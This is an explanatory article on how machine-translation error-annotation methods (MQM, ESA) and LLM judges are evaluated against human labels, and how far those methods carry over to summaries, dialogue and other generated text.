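# Using LLM error-annotation judges from machine translation to evaluate summaries, dialogue and other generated text

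## How error annotation is used to judge translations

Error annotation is a way of assessing a text by marking each mistake, grading its severity, and calculating a quality score from the marks. Machine translation researchers developed it for professional translators, who compare a machine's output with the original and highlight the errors. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models (LLMs) to do this. An LLM that assesses machine-written text is called an LLM judge. In principle, developers could use the same procedure to evaluate summaries, descriptions of data tables, chatbot replies or stories.

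Much of what researchers know about the method comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers set a common test, collect translations from dozens of systems and have people assess them. They then run a second competition on the same translations to see which automatic evaluation methods best reproduce the human assessments. Testing an evaluation method against human judgements is called meta-evaluation.

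### From word overlap and overall ratings to marked errors

Early automatic metrics compared a machine's output with a reference translation written by a person. BLEU, the best known, counts the short word sequences the two share. But *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) points out that a sentence has many correct translations, and word matching penalises the ones that depart from the reference wording. For example, the German sentence "Frau Weber hat den Dienstagstermin abgesagt, weil ihr Sohn krank ist" might have the reference "Ms Weber cancelled the Tuesday appointment because her son is ill". A machine that writes "confirmed" instead of "cancelled" keeps ten of the eleven reference words but reverses the message. The correct translation "Ms Weber called off Tuesday's meeting since her boy is sick" keeps fewer than half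 of them.

Overlap metrics are still useful. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) found that chrF, which compares character sequences, scored individual passages better than any of the twelve general-purpose LLMs they prompted for a score. They could not fully explain this result. GPT-4.1 was better than chrF at ranking whole translation systems.

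Human assessment also had problems. From 2006, WMT asked raters for overall judgements. They first rated adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency on five-point scales, later ranked translations, and from 2017 scored them on a continuous scale. Many of the raters were crowd workers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in ten translations of each test set from the 2020 campaign, some by machines and some by people. Three professionals marked each segment (the unit of text that receives a score). For English to German, the original ratings had put one of the three human translations, a deliberately free paraphrase, in last place, but the error marks put all three above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the old and new system rankings correlated negatively.

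Better raters explain a good part of this. In the same study, a separate group of professionals gave each segment a single rating from 0 to 6 without marking errors, and their system rankings mostly agreed with those based on marked errors. Marking errors did widen the score gap between human and machine translations. Freitag and colleagues argue that it also helps keep correct but non-literal translations from being marked down, because annotators must identify a specific error before they lower the score.

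### Marking errors under MQM

Those translators used a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a general catalogue of translation errors. EU projects produced the catalogue, and users cut it down to suit their needs. The annotator reads the document in order, with the source beside the translation. When she finds an error, she highlights the shortest span of words that contains it and picks a category. The main categories are accuracy (content that the translator added, left out, mistranslated or failed to translate), fluency (such as grammar, spelling and punctuation), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats.

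The annotator then picks a severity, independently of the category. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but does not mislead the reader. A neutral mark records a preference and carries no penalty. Many versions of MQM add a critical level, which Freitag and colleagues dropped because its definition depends so much on what the translation is for. They also limited annotators to marking the five worst errors in each segment. If several errors overlap in the text, the annotator records only the most severe, and a segment too garbled for its errors to be listed separately gets a single "non-translation" mark.

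The usual weights are 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, with 25 for a non-translation. Suppose a machine renders the sentence about Ms Weber as "Ms Weber confirmed the tuesday appointment because her son are ill ." An annotator might mark it like this:

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirmed | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
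| tuesday | Fluency: spelling and capitals | Minor | 1 |
| are | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| space before the full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **7.1** |

A perfect score is zero. Many studies put a minus sign in front of the score so that higher is better, and would report −7.1. A segment's score is the average over its annotators, and a system's score is the average over its segments.

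Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by fixing minor errors at 1, trying weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and resampling their data to see how stable the ranking of systems stayed. Five gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart, though the original MQM standard had recommended 10. The weight therefore suits ranking translation systems, but it was not derived from the harm an error does to a reader. Punctuation errors usually get a low weight because software can easily repair them and the meaning survives. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as when "Let's eat, grandma" becomes "Let's eat grandma", is a major error and gets the full weight of 5.

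### Marking errors under ESA

MQM is slow, and it needs trained annotators, who can be hard to find for smaller languages. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler procedure, known as ESA. Annotators mark each error span as minor or major but don't assign it an error category. They mark omissions, which leave no words to highlight, with a "missing" tag at the end of the translation. They then set the score themselves on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 means that some of the meaning is preserved, 66 that most of it is, and 100 that meaning and grammar are perfect.

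She would make the same four marks on the sentence about Ms Weber and might score it 40, because the reader learns who, which appointment and why, but gets the central fact backwards. No formula links the marks to the score. Marking the errors makes her look at them before she gives an opinion.

Kocmi and colleagues tried ESA and MQM on English-to-German output from twelve systems and one human translator. Each method put 94.9% of the system pairs in the same order as an earlier, independent MQM campaign. ESA took about 34 seconds per segment and MQM 49. Individual error marks were much less consistent. On the same material, two ESA teams found 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment, the new MQM team 0.53, and the earlier MQM campaign 3.37. When MQM annotators repeated their own work two months later, only about 30% of the errors overlapped with their first set. Human error labels can therefore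 support a ranking of systems but are unreliable for any single error, which is a problem when they are used to grade a judge's marks.

WMT has nevertheless largely switched to ESA. In 2025, its annotators used ESA for fourteen of the sixteen language pairs in the evaluation task and kept MQM for the other two.

### Direct scoring and error annotation by an LLM

An LLM judge can score a translation directly or annotate its errors. In an example from Lavie and colleagues, a machine translates the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" In direct scoring, the prompt contains the source, the translation and usually a description of the scale, and the judge returns a number, such as 25 out of 100. In error annotation, the judge returns a list of errors, which should include at least "I" and "Spanish", each with a severity and perhaps a category.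 A few lines of code then turn the list into a score. GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM, two prompting methods from 2023, use error annotation. A judge that follows ESA marks the errors and then chooses the score itself.

A reader who doubts a marked error can check the words it covers, which isn't possible with only a score of 25. But a total can look right even when the marks behind it are wrong. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) describes an evaluator that misses a real error in one place and reports a false one elsewhere. If the two have the same severity, the MQM score is still exactly right. Researchers therefore test scores and spans with different measures.

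### How researchers measure agreement

Segment-level correlation compares the judge's scores with human scores passage by passage. If people give three translations 90, 60 and 40, and the judge gives them 60, 30 and 10, the order is the same and the correlation is 1. Kendall's tau, a common version, depends only on order, while Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. WMT currently uses a related measure, the share of pairs of translations of the same source text that the judge orders, or ties, as people did.

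System-level pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do, based on each system's average score. If people rank three systems A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, the judge gets two of the three pairs right, or 67%. Random mistakes on single passages tend to cancel out in an average, so a judge can rank systems well and still be poor at scoring individual texts. WMT now prefers a "soft" version that also accounts for how statistically certain the difference between two systems is.

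Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on the scores themselves, with a correction for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters disagree systematically. For the scores 90, 60, 40 and 60, 30, 10 above, alpha on squared differences is about 0.42, because the judge's scores are all 30 points too low. By convention, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667. Almaghout and colleagues found that agreement on ESA scores was below that threshold for nearly all language pairs, both between people and between people and LLMs, and they doubt that the threshold is realistic for this task. Error spans need a special form of alpha, because annotators choose the boundaries as well as the labels. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM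 Evaluation* (2026) uses one such form, "unitized" alpha.

For spans the more common measures are precision, the share of the judge's marks that match a human mark, and recall, the share of human marks that the judge found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR ÷ (P + R). Suppose a judge marks three spans in the sentence about Ms Weber: "confirmed the", "are" and "because". The human annotator marked four. How well the judge did depends on what counts as a match:

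- If the boundaries have to be identical, only "are" matches. Precision is 1/3, recall 1/4 and F1 0.29.
- If any overlap will do, "confirmed the" matches too. Precision is 2/3, recall 1/2 and F1 0.57.
- With partial credit, "confirmed the" earns full recall but only 9/13 of a point in precision, since nine of its thirteen characters are in the human span. F1 is 0.53.

These choices can substantially change how evaluators rank. Perrella and colleagues compared thirteen evaluators on WMT data from 2025. xCOMET-XXL, a trained metric (a model fitted to human judgements), came eleventh under exact matching and third under any overlap. They also showed that the any-overlap rule rewards a judge for marking longer spans than necessary. Averaging F1 over translations, instead of pooling all the spans first, rewards a judge for marking too little, because many translations have no errors and an empty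 answer scores full marks on them. Perrella and colleagues recommend partial credit with pooled spans, and WMT (2026) adopted that, counting a minor error as a quarter of a major one.

A judge's F1 score means little unless it is compared with the agreement between human annotators. Using partial credit and pooling, Perrella and colleagues found that one set of professional MQM annotations scored against another reaches an F1 of only 0.28 to 0.44. A judge with an F1 of 0.35 may therefore be doing about as well as a second professional annotator.

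### Reliability and validity

Annotation is reliable if repeated or independent judgements of the same text agree, and valid if the judgements measure the quality they are supposed to measure. Almaghout and colleagues report a case in which LLM judges were reliable but not valid. The texts were translations from English that should have been in Egyptian Arabic, but about 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions told annotators to give zero for the wrong language or variant. The human annotators did so, and their alpha was above 0.90. The four LLMs had the same rule in their prompt but consistently gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate, and their alpha with the human annotators was negative. Human labels were needed to reveal the problem, since running the models again, or adding a fifth with the same fault, would have increased agreement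 without improving the measurement.

Translation has many such labels. Freitag and colleagues released annotations of more than 100,000 segments in 2021. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues sampled 2,854 system outputs from a WMT 2024 collection of nearly 50,000, which professional translators had annotated under ESA. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 error spans in the human evaluation for WMT 2026, all with a severity but no category. Researchers used labels like these to set the weight of a major error, train metrics, and find out which judges to trust.

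Most other kinds of generated text lack human error labels like those that justified the method on translation. A summarisation dataset may come with overall ratings for coherence or accuracy, a dialogue dataset may record which of two replies people preferred, and many tasks have no human judgements at all. A developer can still give an LLM a list of error types and get back marked spans, severities and a total score that look like a translation judge's output. Without human error labels for the task, it is unclear how far to trust those results.

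## How well LLM judges find errors in translations

Translation has many human error labels, so researchers can check an LLM judge's marks against those of professionals. The results depend heavily on how they set up the judge. One judge that combines three LLMs agrees more closely with expert annotators about where the errors are than another expert does. Cheaper models with a plain prompt agree with people less than people agree with each other, mainly on minor errors and omissions. The three-model judge is still less accurate than an expert at a separate task, picking the better of two translations.

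### The first prompting methods

Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced GEMBA-MQM, a method that needs no reference translation, in 2023. They give GPT-4 the source, the translation, the MQM error categories and short definitions of the severities, and ask it to list the errors. The prompt also includes three examples with the errors already marked. These examples stay the same for every language pair, so a user can add a language without writing a new prompt.

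Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, proposed a similar prompt, AutoMQM, and tried it on Google's PaLM models. They tested the marks as well as the scores. "Span precision" is the share of the judge's marked words that people also marked. "Major recall" is the share of major human-marked errors that the judge also marked, whatever severity it gave them. The judge in the earlier example marked "confirmed the", "are" and "because" in the sentence about Ms Weber. Two of these four words match human marks, so its span precision is 50%. It found the only major error, "confirmed", so its major recall is 100%. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, summarise that AutoMQM had high recall on major errors and, with the larger PaLM-2 model, scored single passages better than direct scoring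 did.

In error analysis prompting, the judge first lists the major and minor errors, then counts them to produce a score. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Prompts* that another team later re-evaluated the method and found that its span F1 was lower than GEMBA-MQM's.

MQM-APE tries to remove false alarms. After the judge marks an error, an LLM corrects it, and an LLM then compares the corrected translation with the uncorrected one. If the correction doesn't improve the translation, the method drops the mark. Suppose a judge marks "called off" as an error in "Ms Weber called off Tuesday's meeting". Changing it to "cancelled" doesn't improve the sentence, so the method drops the mark. If the word were "confirmed" instead, changing it to "cancelled" would correct the meaning, and the method would keep the mark. The filter can't recover errors that the judge missed, and it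 needs several LLM calls for each passage. All four methods rely on prompting, though some later judges, such as Remedy-R, use training instead.

These early judges often seemed to raise false alarms, though some of these were real errors that people had let pass. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to annotate Chinese-to-English translations, it marked 3.29 errors per segment, while people had marked 1.59. The researchers checked random samples and found few invented errors; often the model was just stricter than people. For instance, it marked "The battery is working" as a major error because the Chinese sentence means that the battery is in use. The researchers then asked the model to rate each error's severity from 1 to 5 and discarded those below 3. This cut the number of marks from 2,428 to 1,307 and slightly raised the correlation with human scores, from 0.49 to 0.50.

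The 2023 and 2024 scores for these methods came from models that are now out of date. When Popov and colleagues reran the GEMBA-MQM prompt with GPT-5.4 on new English-to-Russian labels, it reached a span F1 of 0.313, below an expert annotator's 0.455. The same model reached 0.487 with a different prompt and different examples.

### Which errors judges miss

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple published a broad test of ordinary LLM judges in October 2026. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each received an adapted version of the human annotators' guidelines, with no worked examples. The open-weight models did little or no reasoning before answering.

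The team used three collections of human labels: WMT's MQM labels from 2023 for English to German and Chinese to English, WMT's ESA labels from 2025, and their own MQM labels for web pages in 70 language pairs. The texts had at least two rounds of human annotation, so the team could measure how well people agreed with each other and how well each LLM agreed with people. On the 2023 labels, counting any overlap as a match, the F1 values were:

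| Marks compared | Between people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

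Most of the models came close to the human agreement level on major errors and mistranslations, but reached only about half of it or less on minor errors. This weakness on minor errors matters more as translation improves, because the best systems make few major errors and differ mostly in their minor ones. It is less of a problem for developers who only need to catch serious mistakes.

Omissions are also hard to find, because they leave no wrong words in the translation and the judge has to check it against the source piece by piece. Gemini did this fairly well, but the other three did not. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4o, which reported no omissions until they added an omission category and an example.

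Results across the 70 language pairs were more mixed. Gemini agreed with people on major errors slightly better than people agreed with each other, with an F1 of 0.24 against 0.20. On the resulting MQM scores, agreement between Gemini and people was significantly higher than agreement between people in 25 language pairs, and significantly lower in seven. But 20 of those 25 pairs didn't include English, and human annotators agreed least on such pairs, which made their agreement easier to exceed. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, Gemini agreed far better with one round of human annotation than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that the other round was faulty, and suggest using LLMs to find such cases.

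They asked each model for the words it was marking and their character positions, but at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words. So they ignored the positions and used the first place in the text where the quoted words appeared, which can be the wrong place if the words occur more than once.

Some errors have no single position. The submission format for WMT's 2026 error-detection task has a separate field for omissions. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge that also looks for inconsistencies, such as a name that changes spelling halfway through. If an inconsistency involves several places and the judge has no single position to report, it leaves the error out of its list of spans.

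### What better instructions and examples can do

Almaghout and colleagues used one prompt for each annotation scheme. Popov and colleagues, mostly at Yandex, studied how much the prompt matters. They took 300 English passages from WMT's 2024 and 2025 tests, each with two Russian translations, favoring passages whose translations differed in quality. Three professional linguists annotated all 600 translations under a protocol called RATE. It resembles MQM but has five severity levels, fewer categories, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

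The linguists spent a median of 14 minutes on each passage, whereas WMT's annotators spent about 68 seconds on each English-to-Russian passage in 2025. Popov and colleagues used two linguists' labels as the standard and scored the third linguist against them in the same way as the judges, which gave the expert F1 of 0.455.

They first gave GPT-5.2 eight sets of instructions. The table shows six of them, of which only GEMBA-MQM came with full worked examples.

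| Instructions | Span F1 |
|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM, with its own three examples | 0.270 |
| MQM guidelines for human annotators, adapted | 0.314 |
| ESA guidelines for human annotators, adapted | 0.355 |
| RATE, short version | 0.342 |
| RATE, full definitions | 0.312 |
| RATE, full definitions with a sample error for each category | 0.393 |

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, longer RATE definitions made results worse unless they included sample errors, and only the version with samples beat both the adapted MQM and ESA guidelines. With Claude Opus 4.6, the short version was slightly better than the one with samples, and with Gemini 3 Flash, all three RATE versions scored about the same. Every RATE version beat both the MQM and ESA guidelines with these two models.

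A RATE prompt could have an unfair advantage on RATE labels, so Popov and colleagues also tested theirs on WMT's 2023 MQM labels, where the short RATE prompt still beat the MQM guidelines. On WMT's ESA labels, though, the ESA guidelines had the highest F1 of any prompt in all three language pairs. Instructions may work better partly because they resemble what the human annotators read.

The quality of worked examples mattered more than their number. Examples converted from WMT's ESA labels to the RATE format lowered F1 to 0.370, from 0.393 with no examples. The only examples that consistently helped were ones that several experts had annotated together, discussing their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Increasing the number of examples from one to eight barely changed the average result, but it made results depend less on which examples were chosen.

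The team then chose two of these agreed examples so that together they covered about 85% of the error categories and severity levels. Adding them to the prompt raised F1 to 0.448. With these examples, the short instructions did as well as the long ones, at 0.457, so the examples provided much of the guidance that the definitions had given. The GEMBA-MQM prompt with the same two examples reached only 0.347.

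Almaghout and colleagues had also tried worked examples, but dropped them because they didn't improve agreement with people. They don't say where the examples came from, but if they took them from ordinary annotations, the two findings are compatible.

The English-to-Russian examples also worked for other language pairs. On English-to-German and Chinese-to-English labels, they gave F1 scores at least as high as two examples in the matching language pair did. This suggests that they helped because they were carefully made and showed a range of errors.

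With the short instructions and the two examples, the choice of model still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 scored 0.487, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.479 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.473. GPT-4.1, a much older model, scored 0.485. The open-weight models all scored below the expert's 0.455: Kimi K2 Thinking reached 0.415, Qwen-235B 0.392 and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 0.246. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about twelve errors per passage, more than twice as many as an expert.

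### Finding errors and ranking translations

The strongest of these judges, which Popov and colleagues call ORBIT-MC, uses Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to annotate the translation separately. Claude then merges the three lists. ORBIT-MC reaches a span F1 of 0.521, compared with the expert's 0.455. Its precision is about the same as the expert's, but its recall is higher: it finds 60% of the errors in the standard, while the expert finds 47%. For severe errors, the judge finds 82% and the expert 65%. The team estimates that annotating 10,000 translations would cost about $1,720 with this judge and $48,920 with one professional.

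The score depends on which model merges the lists. When GPT-5.4 merged the same three lists, F1 dropped to 0.480, slightly below its score alone. Merging three runs of a single model reached 0.508, so combining different companies' models accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers made their design choices using the same 600 translations that produced these scores, so the scores are probably too high. They didn't retune the judge for the five other language pairs they tested, so those results are a fairer check.

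ORBIT-MC did less well at identifying which of two translations had the better MQM score. It matched the experts' labels on 69.3% of the 300 pairs, 18 fewer pairs than the third expert, who matched them on 75.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own reached 74.7%, although it found fewer errors than the combined judge.

One reason finding more errors may not improve the ranking is that an MQM score also depends on severity, and judges often rate severe errors too low. GPT-5.4 marked 75% of the errors that experts considered severe, but gave only 61% of them a severity of at least 3 out of 5. The third expert showed a similar gap, marking 65% and rating 54% at least 3.

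The comparison was also uneven, because the experts saw both translations of a passage and the judge saw one at a time. When the researchers put both translations into a single prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's ranking accuracy rose from 68.0% to 73.3%, GPT-5.4 gained about one point, and Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change. All three models marked fewer errors with higher precision, but their F1 didn't improve. Showing the judge one translation at a time is therefore probably better for finding what is wrong with one system, and showing it both is better for choosing between systems.

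### Why the studies reach different verdicts

Almaghout and colleagues conclude that LLMs can't yet reliably replace human annotators. Popov and colleagues report expert-level error detection. The models and prompts explain part of this. Almaghout and colleagues tested one fast commercial model and three open-weight ones without examples, and Popov and colleagues found that open-weight models stayed below the expert even with good examples. But the two teams also measured agreement differently, and so did Perrella and colleagues. All three used WMT's 2023 labels for English to German and Chinese to English, so their figures show how much the method of measurement matters:

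| Study | What counts as a match | F1 between people | F1 of the best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almaghout and colleagues | Any overlap | 0.51 (average) | 0.44 (average) |
| Popov and colleagues | Any overlap, but each mark can match only once | 0.36 German, 0.43 English | 0.40 German, 0.50 English |
| Perrella and colleagues | Partial credit, and each mark can match only once | 0.37–0.38 German, 0.40–0.42 English | 0.32 German, 0.40 English |

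Agreement between people ranges from 0.36 to 0.51 across the rows, even though all the human annotations come from the same WMT collection. Almaghout and colleagues describe no limit on how many marks one long span can match, and the lack of a limit would raise their values. Popov and colleagues sampled 450 translations for each language pair, which adds some chance variation. An F1 of 0.44 in the first row is therefore worse than an F1 of 0.40 in the second, because the first score is below the human agreement in its row and the second is above it.

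The matching rule can determine whether the judge or the expert scores higher. Popov and colleagues recalculated their English-to-Russian results with the partial-credit rule that Perrella and colleagues recommend. Judges tend to mark longer spans than experts, so the judges' precision fell by 14 to 20 points and the expert's by only about 6. Under this rule, the expert's F1 works out at about 0.40, higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 0.37 and level with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The combined judge lost precision in the same way.

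Perrella and colleagues reject the any-overlap rule because it rewards marks that are too long. Popov and colleagues reply that partial credit lowers the score of a judge that finds the right error but marks different boundaries. Popov and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to decide which marks described the same error, ignoring the boundaries. The expert's F1 was then 0.531 and the combined judge's was 0.564. This supports their view, but GPT-5.4 was part of the combined judge it was grading. The better rule depends on how the marks will be used. An editor who sees a highlighted phrase can usually find the mistake in it, while a program that deletes or replaces the marked words needs exact boundaries.

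Rules for matching error marks vary between studies. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* counts two marks as a full match if they share more than 80% of the shorter one. In its example, a human marks 60 characters and an LLM marks 40, of which 34 are shared, so the marks match fully. Under partial credit, the LLM would get only 0.85 for precision and 0.57 for recall.

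The choice of human labels matters as much as the rule. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which describes the RATE protocol, compares its annotators' marks with WMT's ESA labels for the same translations. The RATE annotators marked 90% of the errors in WMT's labels, but WMT's labels covered only 21% of the errors the RATE annotators found. If a judge finds an error that WMT's labels miss, a comparison with those labels counts it as a false alarm.

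ORBIT-MC's results on other languages fit this explanation. It beat a second human annotator in both language pairs when measured against WMT's MQM labels. Against the sparser ESA labels, it did better than the second annotator on Czech to German but worse on English to Italian and English to Chinese. On English to Italian, it found 70% of the errors people had marked, but only about 10% of its marks matched theirs. Because the labels are sparse, they can't show how many of its other marks were real errors.

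The widest reported gap between LLM judges and human annotators comes from WMT's 2025 competition, where the best judges had an F1 of 9–13% and human annotators had 47%, according to Almaghout and colleagues. WMT calculated F1 from the number of characters that two sets of marks shared, so one long mark counted for more than many short ones. A judge that misses a passage in the wrong language, for example, loses credit for hundreds of characters. Lavie and colleagues, who ran the competition, report that annotators often marked whole segments as errors in lower-resource languages such as Maasai.

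Almaghout and colleagues' own results on WMT's 2025 ESA labels show the same effect. The LLMs scored 0.16 to 0.18 when counting by characters and 0.30 or 0.31 when counting by spans, while people scored 0.43 and 0.45. Perrella and colleagues point out that the same person may have annotated some of these translations twice, so the human figures may also be too high.

Perrella and colleagues took the two language pairs in that competition that had MQM labels, recalculated the results with partial credit, and added four LLMs. Qwen3 235b had the highest F1, at 0.22. WMT had collected only one human annotation for each of these translations, so nobody knows how well a second annotator would have done. WMT's 2026 task should make newer models easier to compare, because its organisers planned to run GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and xCOMET on the same data with the same matching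 rule.

Dividing a judge's F1 by the agreement between people, measured on the same labels with the same matching rule, makes comparisons between studies fairer. The ordinary judges that Almaghout and colleagues tested reach 76% to 86% of human agreement on WMT's 2023 MQM labels and about two-thirds on the 2025 ESA labels. Perrella and colleagues had several human annotations for four test sets, and the best LLM on each reaches between 73% and 104%. ORBIT-MC reaches about 115% on English to Russian with the generous matching rule. These percentages still depend somewhat on the rule, but they give a starting point for other tasks.

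## What has to carry over to another task, and how to test it

Suppose a developer has a judge that works well on translations and now wants to check summaries of news articles. She could reuse four parts of the translation method:

- a trained metric, run on the summaries without any changes
- the procedure of marking errors before giving a score
- the error categories, such as mistranslation and omission
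- the scoring formula, such as 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one

She can use any of these parts without the others. ESA keeps the procedure but has no categories and no formula. Wang and colleagues note that an error-based score depends only on severities, so several other evaluation methods leave out the categories too. *TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds up penalties much as MQM does, but with new categories written for each task. *OpeNLGauge* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) has LLMs mark errors in summaries, dialogue and stories and then choose a rating from "unacceptable" to "excellent", with no formula to turn the marks into the rating. If one part works on a new task, that is only weak evidence that the others will.

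### What translation supplies

A translator has to convey everything in the source and add nothing, so an annotator can compare the two texts side by side. A summary writer has to choose what to keep. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compares translation and summarization in six Indian languages. The English source texts average 139 tokens (words or parts of words), and the human translations average 133 to 161. The news articles are 17 to 24 times as long as their human summaries, so most of the content has to be left out.

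For example, an article might report that a council voted 7–4 to close a library in June because repairing the roof would cost £2 million, and that 3,000 residents had signed a petition to keep it open. A machine summarises it as "The council will close the library in March. Repairing the roof would cost £2 million." A judge can mark "March" as an error, just as it would in a translation. The summary also leaves out the petition. That would be an error in a translation, but whether it is one in a summary depends on what the summary is for.

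Most translation errors also sit in one place. In the library summary, no particular words are wrong, but a link is missing between two sentences, so the reader can't tell that the repair cost is the reason for the closure. Other errors involve several places, as when a character in a story dies and later answers the phone. When Kartáč and colleagues asked LLMs to mark errors in such texts, the models sometimes put two separate passages under one error, and another LLM had to clean up the lists.

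Translation researchers largely share one set of categories, while summarisation researchers use several. SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, covers coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency. Kulkarni and colleagues rate faithfulness, focus, coverage and coherence. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) first tried the four SummEval qualities in languages other than English, but their annotators' agreement was close to zero, so they switched to coherence and completeness. The same word can also mean different things in different tasks. Kartáč and colleagues define coherence in dialogue as how well a reply fits the conversation so far, and in summarisation as how well the summary holds together.

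WMT can use professional translators for its MQM annotations. Mondshine and colleagues relied on crowd workers and students, whose agreement (alpha) averaged 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness, well below the conventional minimum of 0.667. But summaries are not always harder for people to rate than translations. Kulkarni and colleagues had two native speakers rate both kinds of text in each of six languages. The correlation between the two raters averaged 0.66 for the faithfulness of summaries and 0.64 for the adequacy of translations. The researchers had removed the texts with the most disagreement, so both figures somewhat overstate how well the raters agreed.

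Translation and other tasks differ most in the amount of labelled data. *MQM-APE* (2024) uses 106,758 expert-annotated segments from 54 translation systems, all from a single year of WMT. SummEval has 1,600 summaries from 16 systems. Its labels are ratings from 1 to 5 with no marked errors, so researchers can use them to test a judge's scores but not the errors it marks.

Some tasks lack more of this than others. A description of a data table is fairly close to translation because an annotator can check each number against the table, although the writer still chooses which numbers to mention. A short story has no source to check against.

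### Trained metrics used unchanged

Jiang and colleagues tested three translation metrics on other tasks in 2023. Two of them, COMET-22 and COMETKiwi, are trained neural metrics rather than LLM judges, and they output a score without a list of errors. Developers train metrics of this family on several years of WMT's human ratings, as *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) describes. Of the two, only COMET-22 uses a reference translation. The third metric, InstructScore, is an LLM fine-tuned to compare a translation with a reference and list the errors. The table gives Kendall correlations, multiplied by 100.

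| Task | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 42.8 | 36.4 | 40.4 |
| Summarisation | 25.0 | 11.9 | 20.9 |
| Data-to-text | 23.4 | 19.1 | 30.2 |
| Long answers to questions | 24.7 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| Following instructions | 36.2 | 26.5 | 13.9 |
| Story writing | 27.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Maths problems | −4.5 | −9.4 | −3.9 |

When moved from translation to summarisation, COMET-22 loses about two-fifths of its correlation, InstructScore about half and COMETKiwi about two-thirds. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers didn't have human ratings for long answers and used GPT-4's instead.

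Ratings of both summaries and translations are predictable to some extent, and metrics in this comparison do better on the task they were built for. A version of UniEval, a metric trained for summaries, has a correlation of 35.9 on summaries and 16.1 on translations, so lower correlations on summaries don't just mean that ratings of summaries are harder to predict. COMET-22 was still not far behind the best LLM judges of the time on summaries, where GPT-4 scored 29.3 when prompted without examples.

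Kartáč and colleagues later tested InstructScore on the narrower question of whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. Its Kendall correlation with human judgements was 0.23 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and −0.12 on summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset. The best evaluators in their comparison reached 0.68 and 0.56 respectively, so the human judgements were consistent enough for a suitable method to predict them.

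Closely related metrics can differ a lot in how well they carry over to summaries. In Kulkarni and colleagues' data, COMET's Pearson correlations with human ratings were 0.27 and 0.34 for the two translation qualities and between 0.20 and 0.25 for the four summary qualities. xCOMET did about as well on translation, at 0.29 and 0.33, but its correlations on summaries were all slightly below zero. Leiter and Eger (2024), in *PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs*, also found that xCOMET did worse on summaries, with Kendall correlations of −0.07, 0.15 and 0.22 on three sets of summaries, compared with 0.30 to 0.53 on two recent sets of translations.

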